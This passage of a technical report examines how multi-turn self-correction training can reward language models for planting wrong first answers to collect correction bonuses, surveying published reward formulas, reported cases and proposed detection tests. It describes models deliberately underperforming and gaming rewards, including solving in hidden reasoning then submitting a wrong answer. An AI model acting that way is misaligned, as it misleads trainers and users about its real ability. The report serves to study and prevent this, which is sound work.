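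A KL penalty is weakest at the start, when the exploit is just emerging. In the earlier example, where each mistake gains 1.85 points, raising the share of wrong first answers from 10% to 12% adds 0.037 points to the average return but increases the penalty by only about 0.00002. The penalty therefore affects how far the model drifts much more than whether it starts to drift. Baronio and colleagues removed the penalty so that the model could move freely away from its starting point.

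Reasoning models could, in principle, find the exploit more easily. The verifier scores only the answer, so a model could solve the question in its chain of thought and then write a wrong first answer. The correction would no longer depend on luck. If the second attempt can see the earlier reasoning, the model only has to copy the solution. Baronio and colleagues delete the reasoning from previous turns to save space and keep only a short summary, so their model would have to put the solution in the summary or work it out again. But if the model can answer the question, it would usually succeed in solving it again.

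The training applies each turn's reward to the reasoning as well as the answer. If the model happened to find the solution in its chain of thought but then reported something else, and the total return was high, training would make that reasoning more likely too, even if it never mentioned the bonus. This is a prediction based on how the update works, not an experimental result.

### Paying only for the final answer

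Some designers reward only the final answer. Baronio and colleagues describe an earlier method, RLEF, that lets a model revise its code several times and gives one pass-or-fail reward for the last version. Under this rule, with whole-trajectory credit, the earlier four samples receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so the sample that was right twice and the one that corrected a mistake both get +0.5. Training therefore makes the right first answer and the wrong first answer that was later corrected more likely by the same amount.

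The reward therefore neither encourages errors nor directly discourages them. Abbasloo and Cheng make the same point about rewards for final correctness, which are the same for every successful path, even one where the model drops a correct answer and then recovers it. They report that under accuracy-only training, the model increasingly took such paths.

Final-answer reward usually puts some indirect pressure on the model to be right first, because a right first answer earns k on average and a wrong one earns only f. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that rewarding only the second attempt raised accuracy on both. But the pressure disappears if the model fixes its planted mistakes as reliably as it keeps its right answers. Final-answer reward shouldn't create the habit of planting mistakes, but it may not remove a habit the model already learned from a bonus in an earlier stage of training.

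The tie is also easy to break under GRPO. Suppose all four final answers are right, and two follow wrong first answers. The returns are equal, so the group has no effect. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.01 for corrections, dividing by the standard deviation turns that difference into margins of +1 for the corrected mistakes and −1 for the answers that were right throughout.

### Learning mistakes by imitation

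A model could also learn to make mistakes without any reward, by imitating text in which errors come before their corrections. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Physics of Language Models*. They generated school-style word problems with a program and pretrained small models on step-by-step solutions. At the start of each step, with a set probability, they inserted the name of a quantity the model couldn't calculate yet, followed by a marker for going back. They tried error rates from 0.01 to 0.5 and kept the total amount of text constant, so models trained on more errors saw fewer problems.

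The errors improved accuracy. On one set of the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, it rose from 78% with error-free text to 94% at an error rate of 0.5. The group also tried masking, which excludes the erroneous words from the training loss so that the model doesn't learn to produce them. Masking made little difference to accuracy in pretraining. The table shows average accuracy across all their test sets.

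| Training text | Errors included in the loss | Errors masked |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 91.8% | – |
| Real errors, rate 0.2 | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Real errors, rate 0.5 | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Later steps as fake errors, rate 0.2 | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| Later steps as fake errors, rate 0.5 | 74.6% | 73.1% |
| Light fine-tuning on real errors, rate 0.2 | 85.2% | 90.5% |

The models mostly didn't copy the errors. At an error rate of 0.2, a fifteen-step solution in the training text would contain almost four errors on average, but the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. Ye and colleagues explain that a correct step is still the most likely continuation, so a model that favours likely continuations will usually choose it. This can hold even at a rate of 0.5, because the errors are spread over many possibilities. With two correct next steps and eight wrong ones, each correct step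 has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%. However, the models went back two to four times per problem at that rate, and masking reduced this.

The last two kinds of text in the table show that imitation can do harm. The fake errors were steps copied from later in the same solution, which are easy to produce automatically but aren't always wrong at that point. They improved accuracy at a rate of 0.2 and severely damaged it at 0.5. The fine-tuning result comes from LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. When the group applied the smallest version they tried to a model pretrained on error-free text, accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Masking reversed most of that drop, which suggests that the model had learned to make some of the errors without learning to fix them. Larger versions of LoRA roughly matched the error-free model, and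 retraining all the parameters raised accuracy to 96.9%.

Kumar and colleagues' fine-tuning results support the same conclusion for a full-size model. When they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash only on records that began with a wrong answer, its first-answer accuracy still rose by 2.8 points. This evidence is weaker because fine-tuning can leave the first answers out of the loss, in which case the model isn't trained to copy the errors.

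Imitation gives a model no incentive to make errors more often than they appear in the text, whereas a correction bonus can keep raising the error rate as long as errors increase the reward. The two could interact if a developer pretrains on text with many corrected errors and then uses reinforcement learning with a bonus. The pretraining would make the model better at fixing its mistakes and, at high error rates, would also lead it to produce more of the wrong-then-right sequences that the bonus rewards.

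## What has been observed, and how planted mistakes are detected

The clearest published report of planted mistakes in correction training is a single sentence in an appendix. Abbasloo and Cheng, of Microsoft Research, write that the exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase". The report is credible because their own method rewards corrections, so they had little reason to volunteer the problem. But they don't say which model or reward produced the behaviour, how often it happened, how quickly it appears, what the bad first answers looked like or how large a bonus it takes.

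Other mentions of the problem tend to be warnings. Cho and colleagues, for example, based their warning about rewarding only the improvement on the formula, not on a training run. A second observed case is hard to find in research papers, but this is weak evidence that the behaviour is rare. Dharna and colleagues, who collected 26 first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, note that researchers seldom document such episodes formally and mostly share them as anecdotes. A developer who sees first answers getting worse in a trial run will probably change the reward without reporting the problem. System cards, in which laboratories describe a new model's tests and risks, may also contain cases that were never published in a paper.

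Researchers have documented related failures in more detail. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) describes training with a reward for the outcome and smaller ones for steps along the way, such as formatting an action correctly. The total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, describes a similar run in which a model earned more and more points for its behaviour while its accuracy dropped, a drop visible only on held-out questions. Baronio and colleagues tried rewarding programs just for compiling or running, and their model began to produce programs that compiled but didn't work. These aren't planted mistakes, because none of the models had to fail first to earn the extra reward. But they show that training can increase extra rewards at the expense of right answers, and that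 the total reward can still look good while this happens.

### The Microsoft study's controls

In Abbasloo and Cheng's training, the model answers a question, argues against its answer, judges that argument and answers again. It writes the opposing argument even when its first answer is right, in a separate context and without seeing the reference answer. Training updates the model only on its answers and judgment, so it can't increase its reward by learning to write weak objections.

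As calculated earlier, the main reward never scores a response that corrects a mistake higher than one that is right throughout, so the study is a mild test of the exploit. The training questions still leave plenty of room for corrections, because Abbasloo and Cheng kept only the 476 questions, out of 2,629, that the original model answered correctly in 5% to 60% of 32 tries.

Their first control is to compare first-answer accuracy between runs at the same training steps. The table shows the averages over nine benchmarks, with the standard deviation across three training runs.

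| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 27.0% |
| Answer, argue, rule, answer again | 55.6% ± 0.4 | 36.9% ± 0.5 |
| Single answers only | 54.1% ± 0.1 | 37.0% ± 0.4 |
| Review without an opposing argument | 54.2% ± 0.4 | 36.9% ± 0.4 |
| DeepMind recipe | 55.3% ± 0.3 | 32.9% ± 3.7 |

The full method improved first answers about as much as training on single answers did, or slightly more. That rules out planted mistakes on a large scale. The average could still mask a small number of them, because a model that gains 4 points from practice and loses 2 to planted mistakes still improves by 2. Abbasloo and Cheng call this a control rather than a result, since first-answer accuracy rose in every run, even when the exchange after the first answer earned no reward.

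Their comparison of reward formulas comes closer to isolating the effect, but it is too small to be conclusive. With a reward for the first answer alone, Qwen3-8B got 226 of 327 first answers right. It got 232 right with the full reward, and 223 with a version that kept the extra reward for recovery but dropped the ruling. Each figure comes from one training run. If two runs disagree on a tenth of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 6 questions, so the comparison could not reliably detect a model that planted mistakes on one question in fifty.

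The second control measures how often the final answer repeats the challenger's, because a model could plant a mistake, let its opposing argument supply the right answer, and then copy that answer. The rate was 69.3% when only the first answer earned a reward, 70.5% when the later answer also earned one but the model gave no ruling, and between 39.3% and 41.9% when the ruling earned one too. So the method's gains didn't come from more copying. However, a model that planted a mistake and then restored the right answer by itself would also pass this check.

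The third control concerns answers that the verifier can't read. A malformed answer may be the easiest mistake to plant, because the model can solve the question properly and spoil only the layout. In Abbasloo and Cheng's method, an unreadable first answer or ruling replaces the whole reward with −0.75, so the model gains nothing by planting one. Fewer than 2% of first and final answers were unreadable in every run except the DeepMind recipe on Gemma, where the rate for first answers was 4.8% to 5.4%.

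Those Gemma runs also had the weakest first answers of any trained model, but it is unclear whether their rewards encouraged mistakes. Abbasloo and Cheng describe the rewards in this recipe as per turn, "with no discounting across turns". If each attempt earned only its own reward, the bonus of 10 gave the model no reason to start with a mistake. But the phrase could also mean that the second attempt's reward counted in full towards the first, which would have given the model a strong incentive to do so.

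On SAT maths questions, the trained Gemma models averaged 66.7% on first answers and 76.5% after facing their own opposing argument. This resembles planting, but the untrained Gemma also rose, from 45.0% to 56.7%, so the training didn't create the gap. The three runs also differed widely on this test, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points for first answers. Abbasloo and Cheng don't attribute the weak first answers to planting.

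Their test with challengers, described earlier, gives stronger evidence about the full method. Planted mistakes are easy to fix, so if training had taught the models to plant them, the models should have recovered more often when they and the challenger were both wrong. The recovery rate rose only from 3.5% to 4.3% on Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 10.1% to 3.8% on Gemma-2 9B. When the challenger was right, the models also accepted the correction much less often than before training (53.3% instead of 84.1% on Qwen and 55.4% instead of 93.2% on Gemma). Abbasloo and Cheng don't use these figures to test for planting, but the figures suggest that the finished models weren't making mistakes they could easily undo. The exploit Abbasloo and Cheng mention presumably appeared in some other run.

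Abbasloo and Cheng claim that accuracy-only training increasingly leads a model to discard right answers and then recover them, but they give figures only for the discarding. Over 290 training steps, Qwen3-8B's first-answer accuracy rose from 67.6% to 71.4%, while the share of right answers it gave up under challenge rose from 31.8% to 38.9%. The trend held across 30 checkpoints, at about 1.3 points per hundred steps. The model was trained only on single answers, so training included no second turn in which it could recover a right answer. The result is evidence that the model became easier to talk out of right answers, which is a different problem from planting mistakes.

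### Planting and neglect

First answers can also get worse through neglect, when training improves later turns but gives the model little incentive to improve the first. A right first answer then still earns at least as much as a wrong one, whereas with planting the wrong one earns more. Shrinking the correction bonus removes the incentive to plant mistakes, but it doesn't fix neglect, because the first turn still gets too little reward.

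Baronio and colleagues found a weaker first turn with their chosen reward formula. If this is more than chance, it is probably a case of neglect. Besides the discounted sum with γ = 0.4, they tried γ = 0.8 and tried replacing the sum with the maximum of later scores. They also compared their final model with one trained on single turns. With eight turns and 16 trajectories per task, both models produced a correct program for 82% of tasks, but the fastest programs averaged 1.10 times the baseline speed for the multi-turn model and 0.85 times for the single-turn model. With only one turn, the single-turn model was slightly ahead.

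A model that fails first loses points under their reward, as calculated earlier, so these results don't show deliberate error. The comparison between formulas is also evidence against planted mistakes. A γ of 0.8 gives the next turn twice the weight that 0.4 does, so if the model were writing worse first drafts to earn later rewards, those drafts should have been worse at 0.8. The weaker first turn appeared at 0.4, and random variation between training runs could account for it.

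In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect, also without a correction bonus. They trained models on several interactive tasks, including programming problems with up to ten turns, and rewarded success at the end. They then tested the models with fewer turns. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B solved a programming problem in at least one of eight tries.

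| Share of the ten turns allowed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.8% | 51.6% | 54.6% | 56.8% |
| Trained with all ten turns | 31.5% | 54.5% | 60.8% | 66.5% |
| Trained with varying limits | 45.5% | 59.8% | 64.6% | 66.8% |

Training with all ten turns improved the model's performance when it had time to recover from errors, but worsened it otherwise. On the same programming task, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 during training, while the average score of individual steps fell by 0.097. Zhu and colleagues also gave the same partly finished problems to the trained and untrained versions of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The trained version wrote the better next step in 46.8% of cases. That rose to 67.3% when the researchers first inserted an error, and the trained version solved 38.5% of these problems, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version.

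One would expect planted mistakes to weaken a model's early steps and improve its recovery. But this reward gave the models no reason to fail first, since it was the same for an early success and a late one. So even when both changes appear together, they don't show that a model is planting mistakes.

The last row of the table supports neglect as the explanation, because early steps improved once the reward depended on them more often. Zhu and colleagues varied the turn limit at random during training, told the model the limit, and gave no reward to trajectories that ran out of turns. The success rate with a quarter of the turns rose from 31.5% to 45.5%, and the success rate at the full limit did not fall.

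### Telling the two apart

An easy first step is to log the first attempt's score separately throughout training. Planting mistakes raises both the total reward and the gain between attempts, so neither can be used to detect it. A falling first-attempt score shows that something is wrong, and designers can then run further tests to look for the cause.

Training a second copy of the model without the bonus, and with everything else unchanged, shows whether the bonus affects first answers. Kumar and colleagues did this to measure how much their bonus helped correction, and the same comparison can reveal harm. It can't fully distinguish planting mistakes from neglecting the first attempt, because a bonus may also shift learning towards the second attempt. A better control for telling them apart keeps the bonus but doesn't count it towards the first attempt, which removes the incentive to plant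 mistakes while still training the second attempt.

Random variation between runs is the main practical obstacle to detection. The Gemma runs of the DeepMind recipe had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, so an average over three runs is uncertain by about 2.1 points. The recipe's 4.1-point shortfall against single-answer training could therefore be chance. Detecting a 1-point loss with that much variation would take roughly a hundred runs of each kind. A few would be enough at the standard deviation of about 0.4 points found in most of the study's other runs.

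**Removing the second attempt.** One test is to ask the model the same questions but give it only one try. If it makes mistakes because it expects to correct them, its first answers should improve when it knows it won't get a second attempt. Whether the test works depends on what the model is told. In Abbasloo and Cheng's re-run of the DeepMind recipe, the first prompt contains only the question and the answer format, just as in single-answer training. The model can't tell whether a review will follow, so any planting it learned would be a fixed habit, and simply leaving out the second attempt wouldn't change its first answers.

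The prompt therefore has to state the conditions. One version can state that the model's first answer is final, and another that the model will have a chance to revise it. Zhu and colleagues similarly state the total and remaining number of turns in the prompt. Their models still did poorly when told that few turns remained, which is consistent with neglect, although the models trained with all ten turns had never practised under short limits.

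The use of such prompts to detect planted mistakes is inferred from how the incentive works. If a model is right when its answer is final and wrong when it can revise, the difference would be hard to explain by neglect alone. But it could still be innocent, because a model that is told it can revise may write a shorter and less careful first draft. Comparing drafts of similar length would partly control for this.

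**Errors on questions the model used to answer reliably.** A model can plant mistakes on questions it could easily answer, where honest errors should be rare. A developer can find such questions by sampling the original model many times on each one. Abbasloo and Cheng used 32 tries per question when choosing their training questions. Getting all 32 right is still compatible with a true error rate of up to 9%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 tries. The original model also needs a fresh test on the chosen questions, because selecting for perfect scores favours questions on which it was lucky.

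Suppose the original model gets 5 of 500 such questions wrong on the fresh test, and the trained model gets 20 wrong. Lack of ability would then be unlikely to explain most of the new errors, but forgetting could, since training on one kind of problem can damage performance on another. Giving the model a second attempt helps to distinguish forgetting from planted mistakes, because a model should easily fix a planted mistake but not one caused by a lost skill.

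Finding no planted mistakes on easy questions doesn't show that there are none on harder ones. Abbasloo and Cheng trained only on questions that the original model got right at most 60% of the time, so planting would have had to spread from those to the easy questions. Designers can check the training questions by comparing the model's success rate on each one before and after training. A drop from 60% to 20% on some questions while most others improve would be suspicious.

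A model that plants mistakes should be unusually good at fixing its own. *Self-Correction Bench* offers a way to measure this because it places the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the model's own answer or in a user's message. Models usually fix the error less reliably when it is in their own answer, so the opposite result could be a sign of planting. This interpretation is an inference, since the benchmark was built to study errors that models miss.

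A high fix rate alone proves little, because teaching the model to correct itself is the purpose of the training. Zhu and colleagues' models got better at recovering from inserted errors without any bonus. The rate for other models' errors shows how much of the improvement is general skill. If a trained model fixes 15% of comparable errors made by others and 30% of its own, and we assume that it would fix 90% of planted ones, then the planted share of its errors is

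(0.30 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 20%.

This estimate is only as reliable as the comparison errors. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) inserted artificial errors into models' reasoning and found some ability to recover in every model tested, though all but DeepSeek's R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. But artificial errors can be a poor substitute for real ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to fix inserted errors did much worse on errors they made themselves, even when the inserted errors covered the models' own errors well. The models also often repeated a mistake after noticing it, so a low fix rate doesn't prove that they missed the errors.

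Real wrong answers make a fairer comparison. A developer can collect wrong answers to the same questions from the original model and from another model of similar accuracy, then present each one to the trained model as its own first attempt. The questions have to match because planted mistakes will tend to be on easier questions, where any error is easier to fix.

A reasoning model's chain of thought may offer more direct evidence of planted mistakes. A verifier can score both the answer reached there and the answer the model submits, then count how often the first is right and the second is wrong. Some of these mismatches will be accidental copying errors, so designers need to compare their rate with the model's rate before training. A low rate doesn't rule out planted mistakes, since a model can also plant an error in the reasoning itself. This check, too, is a proposal based on how the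 exploit could work.

To help distinguish planted mistakes from neglect, a developer could train copies of the model at α = 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 2 and 10. If the first attempt is credited with the whole trajectory's reward (γ = 1), and the model fixes planted mistakes as reliably as it keeps right answers, planting mistakes increases the reward only when α is above 1. Planting should therefore leave first-answer accuracy roughly steady up to α = 1 and lower it above that, a threshold that neglect doesn't predict. GRPO should make the drop fairly abrupt because it divides by the standard deviation.

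Changing γ makes the test more specific. Halving γ from 1 to 0.5 moves the break-even point to α = 2, so a bonus of 1.5 should encourage planted mistakes at γ = 1 but not at γ = 0.5. If larger bonuses made first answers worse in general, we would not expect the decline to follow that shift.

The idea of testing a range of bonus sizes is also inferred from the arithmetic, although researchers have varied a single reward setting and measured the behaviour before. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for refusing a valid challenge from 0.5 to 2, their model accepted valid challenges 6.5 points more often and kept right answers 5.3 points less often. Testing five bonus sizes with three runs each would take 15 training runs, which is practical for a small model but perhaps not for a large one.

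A sweep that finds no drop doesn't show that a large bonus is safe, because the model may have sampled too few rewarded mistakes to learn from them. The break-even point also depends on the keep and fix rates and can fall below α = 1, so the developer has to measure both rates at each checkpoint to know where to expect the drop.

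## Making a right first answer worth the most

The most direct way to stop a model from planting mistakes to correct later is to change the rewards so that a right first answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one that the model then corrects. For answers with partial scores, this means a higher first score never lowers the total reward when the later scores stay the same.

This test is stricter than the break-even condition, which depends on how often the model currently keeps right answers and fixes wrong ones. If a reward passes the test and the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, the model gains nothing from planting a mistake, even one it is certain to fix. If the model sometimes changes right answers to wrong ones, a right first answer has to earn a somewhat higher reward than a corrected one to make up for that risk.

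The table shows the results of the test for four published rewards and, for comparison, for a hypothetical version of DeepMind's reward in which the bonus is still 10 but both attempts share the total. Cho and colleagues train small models to correct their code without seeing test results. In *ReflexiCoder*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) train a model to write a program, reflect on it and rewrite it, all in one output. Han and colleagues train models to answer a question, judge the answer and revise it only if they judge it wrong. The row for Abbasloo and Cheng covers the case where the opposing argument is wrong and the model judges it correctly.

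| Reward | Right, right | Wrong, right | Right, wrong | Wrong, wrong | Error pays if the fix rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind bonus, shared total | 2 | 11 | −9 | 0 | 13% |
| Cho and colleagues | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 45% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 2.51 | 3.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 54% |
| Abbasloo and Cheng | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 96% |
| Han and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | −0.3 | never |

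All these figures are calculated from the published formulas. They leave out KL penalties and, in the last row, a constant reward for correct formatting. The last column assumes the model keeps 95% of its right answers. In the last row, "right, right" means the model accepts its right answer and stops.

Two of the four published rewards fail the test, one is exactly at the limit, and one passes by a tenth of a point. The two failing rewards are riskier than the last column suggests, because although few models fix half of their unintended errors, a model will probably fix most of the errors it makes on purpose.

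### A reward that fails the test and still works

Cho and colleagues start from the improvement, r2 − r1, and add back a share of the first score. They call this share a discount factor, but it discounts the first score and not a later reward, so the letter c is clearer. The total is

c × r1 + (r2 − r1) = r2 − (1 − c) × r1.

They set c to 0.5, which gives r2 − 0.5 × r1. A right first answer therefore directly subtracts half a point. It still raises the average total if it makes a right second answer more than 50 percentage points more likely, that is, if k − f is above 0.5.

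Small models meet this condition easily because they rarely change an answer, so the second program is usually right if the first was and wrong if it wasn't. The table shows results on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, with k and f calculated from the published flips.

| Model | First answer, before | First answer, after | Second answer, after | k, after | f, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
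| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0% | 45.0% | 54.2% | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.4% | 57.2% | 59.4% | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 16.6% | 48.2% | 60.4% | 0.98 | 0.25 |

First answers improved in all three models, even though the formula subtracts half of the first score. For Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder, much of the rise probably came from learning the expected answer format, since the original models already scored 43.8% and 46.4% when the prompt included three worked examples. That explanation fits Llama less well, because it originally scored only 27.6% with examples. On HumanEval and ODEX, two sets of problems outside the training data, first-answer accuracy rose in five of six comparisons and fell by 1.1 points in the sixth.

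Cho and colleagues also trained a version only on second attempts, using a fixed set of first answers. On MBPP, this version's first answers were slightly better than the main method's for Qwen (46.4% against 45.0%, or seven questions out of 500) but much worse for Llama (16.6%) and DeepSeek-Coder (36.4%). If the main method's reward had taught the models to plant many mistakes, that method's first answers should have been worse for all three models.

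So the reward works, but only because the models are poor at correction, which the training is supposed to change. Before training, Qwen fixed 1.3% of its wrong programs, and k − f was 0.99. Afterwards k − f was 0.76. (These margins are approximate, because the rates count a program as right only if it passes every test, while the reward uses the share of tests passed.) If Qwen still kept 96% of its right programs but learned to fix more than 46% of its wrong ones, a wrong first answer would earn more on average than a right one. Qwen may already be able to fix mistakes it plants on purpose more often than that. If it fixed them nine times in ten, a planted mistake would earn 0.90 on average, compared with 0.46 for a right first answer.

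Extra turns would make this worse. Cho and colleagues trained on two turns and suggest that later work use more. Under their general formula, a program that becomes correct only on the last turn always earns 1, while a program that is correct from the start earns 0.5 over two turns, 0.25 over three and 0.125 over four.

### What happened at other weights

Cho and colleagues also tried three other values of c. Apart from a constant factor, the reward for each value of c is the same as the reward with a correction bonus of α = 2/c − 1 that counts in full towards the first attempt (γ = 1). Their comparison therefore also tests four bonus sizes, although they don't describe it that way.

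| c | Reward | Equivalent α | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | r2 − r1 | no limit | first scores often fell |
| 0.5 | r2 − 0.5 × r1 | 3 | both attempts improved |
| 1 | r2 | 1 | model didn't learn to correct itself |
| 2 | r1 + r2 | 0 | unstable training |

Cho and colleagues found that at c = 0, training raised the difference between the two scores, often by "deliberately decreasing" the first. Their earlier warning about this reward was based on its formula, but here they report the behaviour in training. This is a second published report of what look like planted mistakes, and it is more useful than Abbasloo and Cheng's remark because it identifies the reward that produced them. The evidence is still thin, because Cho and colleagues describe the effect from learning curves, without test results that would show how many first answers the model could have got right.

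The order of the results fits the payoff test. The two values of c that pass, 1 and 2, produced no reported drop in first-answer accuracy, while the value furthest from passing produced one. The reward fails the test at c = 0.5, but the models fixed honest errors too rarely to gain reward by making them.

### ReflexiCoder's extra pay for improvement

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to correct its programs without running them. They write that the highest reward goes to a model whose first program is right and needs only one brief round of polishing, but their published formula and coefficients produce a different ranking. The table breaks down the total reward for a single reflection, the minimum the required output format allows.

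| Part of the reward | Right, right | Wrong, right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format | 1 | 1 |
| Final program passes every test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change from one version to the next | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Right result, divided by number of reflections | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from first version to last | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.51 | 3.75 |

Most of the difference comes from the last part, which belongs to an efficiency term. The term is meant to encourage large improvements in few steps, but a program that is right from the start can't improve, so it can't earn this point. The model also can't avoid the comparison by skipping the reflection, because an output without one breaks the format and loses the whole reward.

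A small flaw in the first program can also raise the total reward. If the first program fails one test in ten and the second passes them all, the total is 2.79, which is 0.28 more than for two correct programs. The part of the reward for change between versions rises steeply at first, so a gain of 0.1 in the score gets about three quarters of that part's maximum.

A bonus of 1.24 points for a first program that passes every test would remove the advantage of starting wrong, but only if the bonus were all or nothing. If it were proportional to the share of tests passed, a program that failed one test in ten would lose only 0.12 points of the bonus and gain 0.28. A proportional bonus would have to be about 3.1 points to offset the small flaws that gain the most.

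The published results don't suggest that the model learned a general habit of starting wrong. It solved 52.2% of the competition problems in LiveCodeBench on a single attempt without the instruction to reflect, compared with 37.8% for the original Qwen3-8B. It averaged 5.2 points more on three hard benchmarks than a model that Jiang and colleagues trained with a plain pass-or-fail reward. Removing the efficiency term lowered the single-attempt score on LiveCodeBench by 9.8 points, and removing the reward for change between versions lowered it by 13.0. If these two parts had taught the model to start wrong in all conditions, removing them should have raised the score.

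However, the single-attempt test removes the prompt that tells the model a reflection will follow, so a model that plants mistakes only when it expects to correct them would still do well. Measuring the first program's accuracy with the reflection prompt present would settle whether this happens.

Two other results are ambiguous. With the prompt, the model reflected exactly once on all 164 HumanEval problems, which Jiang and colleagues take as a sign that its first program was already right. But under the formula, a second reflection lowers the total whether the first program was right (from 2.51 to 2.01) or was wrong and fixed by the first reflection (from 3.75 to 3.12). The model also reasoned more briefly with the prompt, using 1,743 tokens on average instead of 2,701. This could be the efficiency that the group credits to its training, or the model could be writing less careful first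 drafts because a revision will follow. Final accuracy was slightly higher with the prompt (95.7% against 94.5%), so the model must have corrected any extra errors in its first programs.

### A charge for every revision

Han and colleagues set out to reward successful corrections, but their coefficients do something else. In the second stage of training, a right final answer earns 1 point, and a separate term depends on the revision:

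- −0.1 if it turns a wrong answer into a right one
- −0.3 if a wrong answer stays wrong
- −0.5 if a right answer stays right
- −0.5 if a right answer becomes wrong
- 0 if the model doesn't revise

Every revision lowers the reward, and a successful correction lowers it least. A model that answers correctly and stops earns 1.0, while one that corrects a mistake earns 0.9. If the first coefficient were +0.1, which would fit the stated aim better, a corrected mistake would earn 1.1, more than a right first answer, and the reward would fail the test.

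The margin of 0.1 is thin because the model sometimes judges a right answer to be wrong. It then has to revise, and earns only 0.5 even if the revised answer is still right. If this happens to more than 20% of right answers, a planted mistake that the model always detects and fixes earns more on average. After the first stage of training, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly rejected about 7% of its right answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. On AMC, another set of competition problems, it rejected about 20%, almost exactly the break-even rate. If some of the needless revisions also make the answer wrong, the break-even rate is lower.

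The first stage left the revised answer out of the update, while the second trains the whole trajectory, including both answers. Across eight tests, the second stage raised Qwen2.5-7B's average final accuracy from 43.9% to 48.0%, compared with 46.6% for the same base model trained with ordinary GRPO. These scores cover only final answers, so the gain could have come from better first answers, better revisions or both. They rule out serious damage to final accuracy, but we can't tell from them whether the model started making mistakes that it then repaired.

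### A tie that depends on the opposing argument

Abbasloo and Cheng's reward has more cases because it also depends on whether the opposing argument reaches the right answer. The table gives the totals when the model judges that argument correctly, which adds 0.4 to the reward.

| First answer | Opposing argument | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right or wrong | 2.4 | 0.9 |
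| wrong | right | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| wrong | wrong | 2.4 | 0.4 |

As calculated earlier, a right answer kept against a wrong argument and a mistake corrected without help both earn 2.4. The final answer counts double when the first answer and the argument were both wrong, because the model then has no right answer to adopt and has to find one itself. In every other case, a right first answer earns more than a wrong one.

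This design has a safeguard that the two-attempt format lacks. A model that plants a mistake earns 2.4 only if its own opposing argument misses the right answer, and the training never rewards that argument for being weak. Suppose the model keeps 95% of its right answers, fixes all its planted mistakes and always judges the argument correctly. A right first answer then earns 2.325 on average. A planted mistake earns 2.4 minus the share of cases in which the opposing argument reaches the right answer, so it earns more than a right first answer only if that share is below 7.5%. On a question the model can answer, its argument against a wrong answer would probably reach the right one more often than that.

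Lowering the multiplier on the final answer from 2 to 1.9 would be enough to remove the tie. It would reduce the reward for a repaired mistake to 2.3 and leave the rewards for right first answers unchanged. The 5% of right answers that the model spoils would then be too few to make planting mistakes worthwhile, even if the opposing argument never found the answer.

### Anchoring the reward to the first turn

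In *MusaCoder*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Moore Threads, a maker of graphics processors, train models to write low-level programs for such chips. The model first practises on single attempts, then on several turns with feedback from running its code. Their reward, called PrimeEcho, ties the reward for the whole exchange to the first turn. They say it is meant to let the model learn from later feedback while limiting reward hacking across turns and protecting the quality of programs written in one go.

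The simplest reward of this kind adds the first score to the best score. The model earns 2 if its first answer is right, even if its second is wrong. It earns 1 if it corrects a wrong first answer and 0 if both answers are wrong. A right first answer therefore always earns at least 1 point more than a wrong one. When answers can receive partial scores, deliberately lowering the first score by any amount also always reduces the reward, because no later improvement can restore that score. The model still has a reason to correct unintended errors, since doing so raises the best score.

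Using the best score removes any penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. This is acceptable for graphics programs, because a developer can run every version and keep the fastest one that works. It would be a poor fit for intrinsic self-correction, where nobody tells the model which of its answers was right.

Cheng and colleagues report that their 9-billion-parameter model matches or beats leading closed models on KernelBench, a test of writing such programs, and that their 27-billion-parameter model sets a new record. Their training also included synthetic data, fine-tuning on verified programs, a method for retrying problems on which every sample failed, and a filter for outdated samples. The results therefore show that first-turn anchoring is compatible with strong performance, but not how much it contributed.

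### Why a correctness gate doesn't help

When extra rewards lead a model to give fewer right answers, a common remedy is a correctness gate, which gives the extra rewards only if the final answer is right. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends a gate when a model has learned to exploit a reward with several parts, as in the run described earlier, where points for behaviour rose while accuracy fell. A gate greatly reduces the reward for this kind of failure, because the model gets no points for good behaviour when its answer is wrong.

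The gate doesn't block a planted mistake that the model then corrects, because the final answer is right. If the extra reward is a fixed bonus for a correction, the gate changes nothing, since the bonus already requires a right second answer. If the extra reward is a multiple of the difference between the two answers' scores, the gate removes the penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one, which leaves a fixed bonus for corrections. In the earlier example with a bonus of 10, that change raised the break-even fix rate only from 13% to 18%.

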